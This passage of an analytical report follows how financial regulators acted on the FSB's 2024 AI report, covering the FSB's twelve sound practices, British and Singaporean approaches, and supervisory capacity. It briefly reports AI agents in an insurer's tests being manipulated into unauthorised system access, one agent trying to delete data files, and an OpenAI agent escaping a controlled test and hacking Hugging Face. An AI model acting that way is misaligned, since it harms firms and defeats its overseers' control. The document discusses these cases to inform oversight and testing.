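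It is also unclear whether the market is becoming more or less concentrated. The FSB pointed to cheaper open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, which a bank can download and run on its own computers. In July 2025, six of the top 25 language models on a popular ranking had open-source licences. Meanwhile, the big technology companies were expanding into more layers of the supply chain. A bank that buys several layers from one company gets products that work well together, but it also finds it harder to switch to another provider.

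### Data collection since October 2025

When it released the monitoring report, the FSB (2025) promised to help its members align their definitions and indicators. That April, it had already published a common format for reporting operational and cyber incidents, which authorities could also use for incidents involving AI. The FSB published its 2026 work programme in February, and its most visible AI product that year was a set of sound practices for firms, completed in October. Authorities still need a common way to count the models banks use, though the practices may improve how banks run them.

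Most respondents to the FSB's survey planned to collect more data. In the first half of 2025, the OECD ran a survey for Italy's national authorities that targeted every supervised firm in the financial market. This should reduce the bias towards large firms if enough firms answer. One authority, which the FSB did not name, got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey and credited its simple questions, an approach other authorities could easily adopt.

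The Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The UK government also asked them for annual reports, but on how their supervision supports innovation and growth, not on where banks use AI.

At least one large international survey now covers AI in financial services. The Bank for International Settlements and the IMF were partners in it, according to SME Finance Forum's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Asking firms in many countries the same questions makes their answers easier to compare, but not more reliable. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which presents the results, reports that 53% of industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI and still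 reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. Ready-made tools may have become cheap and good enough to make this possible, or firms may exaggerate how advanced they are, as the FSB suspected in 2024.

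## What authorities did about their rules and their supervisory skills

The FSB's other two recommendations were that authorities assess whether their rules are adequate and strengthen their ability to supervise AI. By late 2026 authorities had done a lot of work on both, but some of it began before the FSB's advice. For example, Singapore's central bank had convened a group of firms to study AI risks in 2023, and Hong Kong's had opened a testing programme for generative AI in 2024. The clearest follow-up to the 2024 report came from the FSB itself, as advice to firms rather than authorities.

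### Twelve practices for firms

The FSB published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for comment on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The draft starts from the four main vulnerabilities in the 2024 report and offers firms a "menu" of 12 practices, with case studies from unnamed banks and insurers.

Practices 1 to 4 concern how a firm governs AI as a whole. Under them, the board decides what the firm wants from AI and how much risk it will accept, named people are accountable, and the firm keeps an inventory of its AI and trains its staff. Practices 5 to 10 cover the stages of an individual use of AI, from the first risk assessment through the choice of model, data, explainability and testing to human oversight. Practices 11 and 12 cover cyber and other technology risks, and outside suppliers.

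Under practice 5, a firm judges the materiality and the risk of each use of AI. Materiality is how much the use matters to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal duties, while risk is how much harm it could do. For example, a bank might let an AI agent tidy up meeting notes and give it access to the whole client database so that it can spell names correctly. The task hardly matters, but the agent could do enormous damage if it leaked or deleted the database, so the bank should control it far more tightly than the task's materiality alone would justify. A count of highly material uses, like the one in the British surveys, would not include this agent.

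Practice 10, on human oversight, addresses the problem in the earlier loan example, where an officer who sees 200 recommendations a day stops reading them. The FSB wrote that oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It said a person could approve every decision, step in only when the system reports low confidence, or set the limits within which the system acts alone. Firms could also install a kill switch or let customers appeal. The FSB suggested that firms track how often staff override the AI and investigate if they almost never do.

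That is good advice, but an officer who approves 199 out of 200 recommendations may have stopped paying attention or may have an excellent model. The bank could find out which by adding a few deliberately bad recommendations to the queue.

Practice 12 is about suppliers. If a supplier will not disclose enough about its model, the firm can test more before launch, restrict the model to low-risk uses, supervise it more closely or demand warranties. The FSB called such measures "sub-optimal", and added that a firm may decide not to use the model if none of them is enough. For important uses, a firm should also plan how to switch to another supplier or do the work by hand. Some large banks now read their suppliers' release notes to catch AI features that nobody approved, and require suppliers by contract to notify them of changes. These steps would help the bank in the loan example notice that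 its supplier had updated the model after the test, but would not let it see the training data.

### What changed after the consultation

Firms and others had six weeks to comment. The respondents that the FSB (2026) lists include banking and insurance associations from several countries, a group that works on AI standards and at least one private individual.

The biggest changes concerned AI agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB's final version calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk cases and clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. These changes strengthened an idea already in the June draft, which suggested human approval for high-risk actions and two approvals for payments above a certain value. The FSB explained that firms had become more interested in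 agents and that agents carry distinct risks.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to The Express Tribune, it instead warned that agents do not think like people and can pursue the goals they are given in surprising ways.

This was a sensible correction. Some controls for employees also work for software agents, such as giving each agent its own identity and only the access it needs. But a bank also relies on its employees to fear dismissal or prison and to question odd instructions, and it can't count on an agent to do either. The new warning is about as close as the FSB has come to giving firms practical advice on misaligned AI systems.

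DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports further additions on documentation, transparency and suppliers. It also describes a case study of a large life insurer, whose tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. In testing, one agent also tried to delete data files. These findings support the FSB's advice to test agents before giving them access to anything important.

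### Advice to firms is not a review of the rules

When it opened the consultation, the FSB (2026) said that it did not intend the practices to establish an international standard or to prescribe how firms adopt AI. DIGIT likewise describes the final October practices as voluntary and not binding international standards. The June draft has sentences like "Financial institutions define clear roles and responsibilities", written as if describing what firms already do, so it is unclear whether a firm that does otherwise is doing anything wrong.

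Although the FSB's draft practices are voluntary, the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervision and suggests that firms compare their own governance with them (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Such influence seems likely, because an examiner with no other text on AI agents may well use this one. It could be greatest in the United States, where the April 2026 model risk guidance does not cover generative AI or agents. The practices cover both, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for them. Oddly, the draft lists the 2026 US guidance among the documents that firms can build on when they assess their AI.

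None of this amounts to the review that the FSB recommended in 2024, which would identify the rules that apply to each vulnerability and assess whether they would work. The practices instead describe what firms can do themselves, such as improving their own AI policies, but firms can't fix inadequate laws.

The gap is widest for market correlation. The draft warns that firms relying on the same models or data may behave alike and make a crisis worse, but none of the 12 practices addresses this. On concentration, it advises each firm to monitor its own exposure to suppliers and explore joint exercises with them. In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, rightly calls the list of risks "comprehensive at the level of the individual institution".

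The FSB has also written a consultation report on "regulatory and supervisory modernisation", at the request of the United States, which held the G20 presidency. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists it among the papers for the G20 in October. The report proposes high-level principles for making regulation in general more effective, efficient and forward-looking. Although this project sounds closer to a review, an authority could adopt every principle without checking whether its rules can cope with AI.

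### Guidance for insurance and securities supervisors

Two standard-setting bodies have written directly for supervisors. In July 2025 the IAIS published a paper on the supervision of AI in insurance. It explains how the IAIS's existing principles apply to AI, including those on governance, security and the fair treatment of customers, and creates no new requirements. A supervisor who already has the power to question an insurer about its pricing can use the paper to decide what to ask when an algorithm sets the price. The IAIS had released a draft for comment in November 2024, the same month as the FSB's report, so the FSB's recommendation can hardly have prompted the paper.

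IOSCO followed in May 2026 with an AI Supervisory Toolkit for securities regulators, which the GFMA cites in its comments on the FSB's draft. It too is meant to help supervisors examine AI and does not bind the firms they supervise. Both publications are at least as relevant to the FSB's third recommendation as to its second, because they help authorities use their existing rules.

### Britain: existing rules, with examples

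The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the British financial system as a whole, published a report on AI in April 2025. It covered AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber attacks, a list close to the FSB's. Unlike the sound practices, the report treats the risk of firms acting alike as a problem for the authorities. The committee decided to monitor these risks more closely before judging whether they called for new measures.

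A month later, the Bank and the FCA set up an AI Consortium to hear from firms and other experts about how the technology is developing. The FSB had advised authorities to gather information, though the Bank and the FCA had been doing so through surveys since 2019.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked for stress tests designed around AI, and for practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate critical third parties. The Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, although the legal framework had existed for more than a year.

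The FCA has since moved some way towards what the committee wanted. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports that it published a review of AI in retail finance after the MPs' criticism. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can try out AI with the regulator's support.

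Examples suit technology-neutral rules because they show firms how the regulator would apply a rule to a particular chatbot or lending model without changing the rule itself. But each example shows only how one firm behaved, so examples cannot replace the stress tests, which could show what happens when many firms' systems respond to the same shock.

In Britain, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of authorities and firms, keeps a library of severe but plausible scenarios for firms to practise with. The 2026 edition added AI. In one scenario, according to the FSB, a criminal uses AI agents to get around a firm's internal controls, creates fake staff accounts and uses them to steal data and money.

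### Singapore: guidelines written for AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and supervises its banks, insurers and markets. In 2023 it convened Project MindForge, a group of financial firms and technology companies. The group published a paper on the risks and opportunities of generative AI for banks that November, and a toolkit for managing AI risks in March 2026.

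In November 2025, MAS also proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all the financial institutions it supervises. Boards would oversee AI risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and apply controls throughout each system's life. They would have a year to adapt once MAS issued the final text. MAS guidelines are not law, but they have more force than the American model risk guidance because MAS can take a firm's failure to follow them into account when it assesses how risky the firm is.

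The proposal looks a lot like the FSB's sound practices, which came out seven months later. This is probably because Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the FSB group that wrote them. If so, Singapore shaped the FSB's advice more than it followed it.

If the bank in the loan example were in Singapore and the guidelines were in force, an examiner could ask where the language model appears in the bank's inventory and how the bank rated its risk. A British examiner would have to reason from the general principles on model risk and the FCA's examples. The Singaporean approach gives a bank less room to argue that it wasn't told what to do, but the British one will need fewer revisions as the technology changes. Neither would stop forty lenders from rejecting the same builders, though the Bank of England does monitor that kind of risk.

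### Frontier AI and the letters to the G20

In June the FSB said it had not developed the sound practices to address the recent risks from frontier AI, although some would help. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* notes that the consultation opened amid growing concern about cyber security, partly because the AI company Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos. Neither DIGIT nor The Express Tribune reports that the FSB widened the scope in October to cover frontier AI.

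In its June draft, the FSB warns that some advanced models can find and exploit weaknesses in software on their own. It advises firms to check whether they can install software fixes fast enough, to divide their networks so that one breach does not expose everything, and to give AI agents only the access they need. Firms can also use the same models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The FSB refers firms to 2026 publications on cyber risk by authorities in Germany, Australia, Canada and Britain.

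Events over the summer made the subject more urgent. In July, The Express Tribune reports, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 31 August Andrew Bailey sent the G20 the letter that cautioned ministers about frontier AI. In the headline of its press release, the FSB said its chair "warns of risks" from such models. Bailey wrote again on 12 October. According to the FSB text that Basar reproduces, he names AI alongside volatile government bond markets and weaknesses in private credit, and calls for continued vigilance. He also introduces the final sound practices and says the safe adoption of AI will remain important on the FSB's agenda in 2027.

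In the FSB's summary, the letters call for vigilance but do not withdraw the 2024 judgement or commit any authority to changing a rule. Their warning does raise doubts about part of the reasoning behind that judgement, which was that AI mostly makes familiar problems more important. Suppose a supervisor expects banks to repair serious software flaws within 30 days. This is reasonable if criminals need three months to exploit a flaw, but nearly useless if they need three hours. A bank could then follow the rule and still be unprotected against a familiar type of attack.

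### Can supervisors keep up?

In 2024 the FSB cited a survey in which most regulators reported a shortage of technical skills. Progress on skills since then is harder to trace than progress on guidance. The FSB has published detailed advice on skills for firms. Practice 4 covers basic training for all staff, specialist training for developers, auditors and risk managers, and briefings for the board. Supervisors could adopt most of this list, and probably should, because examiners need to know at least enough to tell when a bank's specialist is claiming more than they know.

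Authorities have learned largely by working with firms. The FSB lists MindForge, the British AI Consortium and Hong Kong's testing programme among the projects through which authorities develop guidance and learn about AI. In Hong Kong, the authority gives participating banks supervisory advice, technical support and computing power, and its staff can watch systems being built. It has extended the programme from banking to insurance, securities and pensions.

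This is a practical, low-cost way to learn, but the banks that volunteer for a regulator's testing programme are likely to be those with competent teams and presentable projects. Supervisors who have seen many such banks may still be unprepared for a badly run lender that hastily bought a chatbot. Working so closely with the industry may also make authorities slower to criticise it.

Training alone will not be enough if firms use agents on a large scale. The FSB's draft notes that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. If a bank's agents complete 500 tasks a day with 200 steps each, they produce 100,000 recorded steps. An examiner who read one step every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in eight hours, so it would take about 35 examiners a full working day to read one day's records from one bank. Examiners would instead read a sample, and might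 miss a step where an agent went wrong.

The strongest case for SupTech, the technology supervisors use in their own work, is the need to check AI agents. The FSB expects that firms may need AI to monitor their agents, and supervisors who want to verify the results will probably need it too. Some SupTech is older than the FSB's advice. The European Central Bank, for instance, had already built Athena, which helps its supervisors find and compare information in documents about banks, though checking the behaviour of agents is a harder task.

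Supervisors that use AI would face some of the problems they worry about in banks. They would have to validate a model whose training data they may not be able to see, and they might buy it from the same few companies that supply the banks. If the two models have the same weakness, the supervisor could approve the mistakes it most needs to catch. An authority can reduce this danger by using a different model from those used by the banks it examines and by having people check some of the cases the software passes. Both measures require staff who understand the technology.
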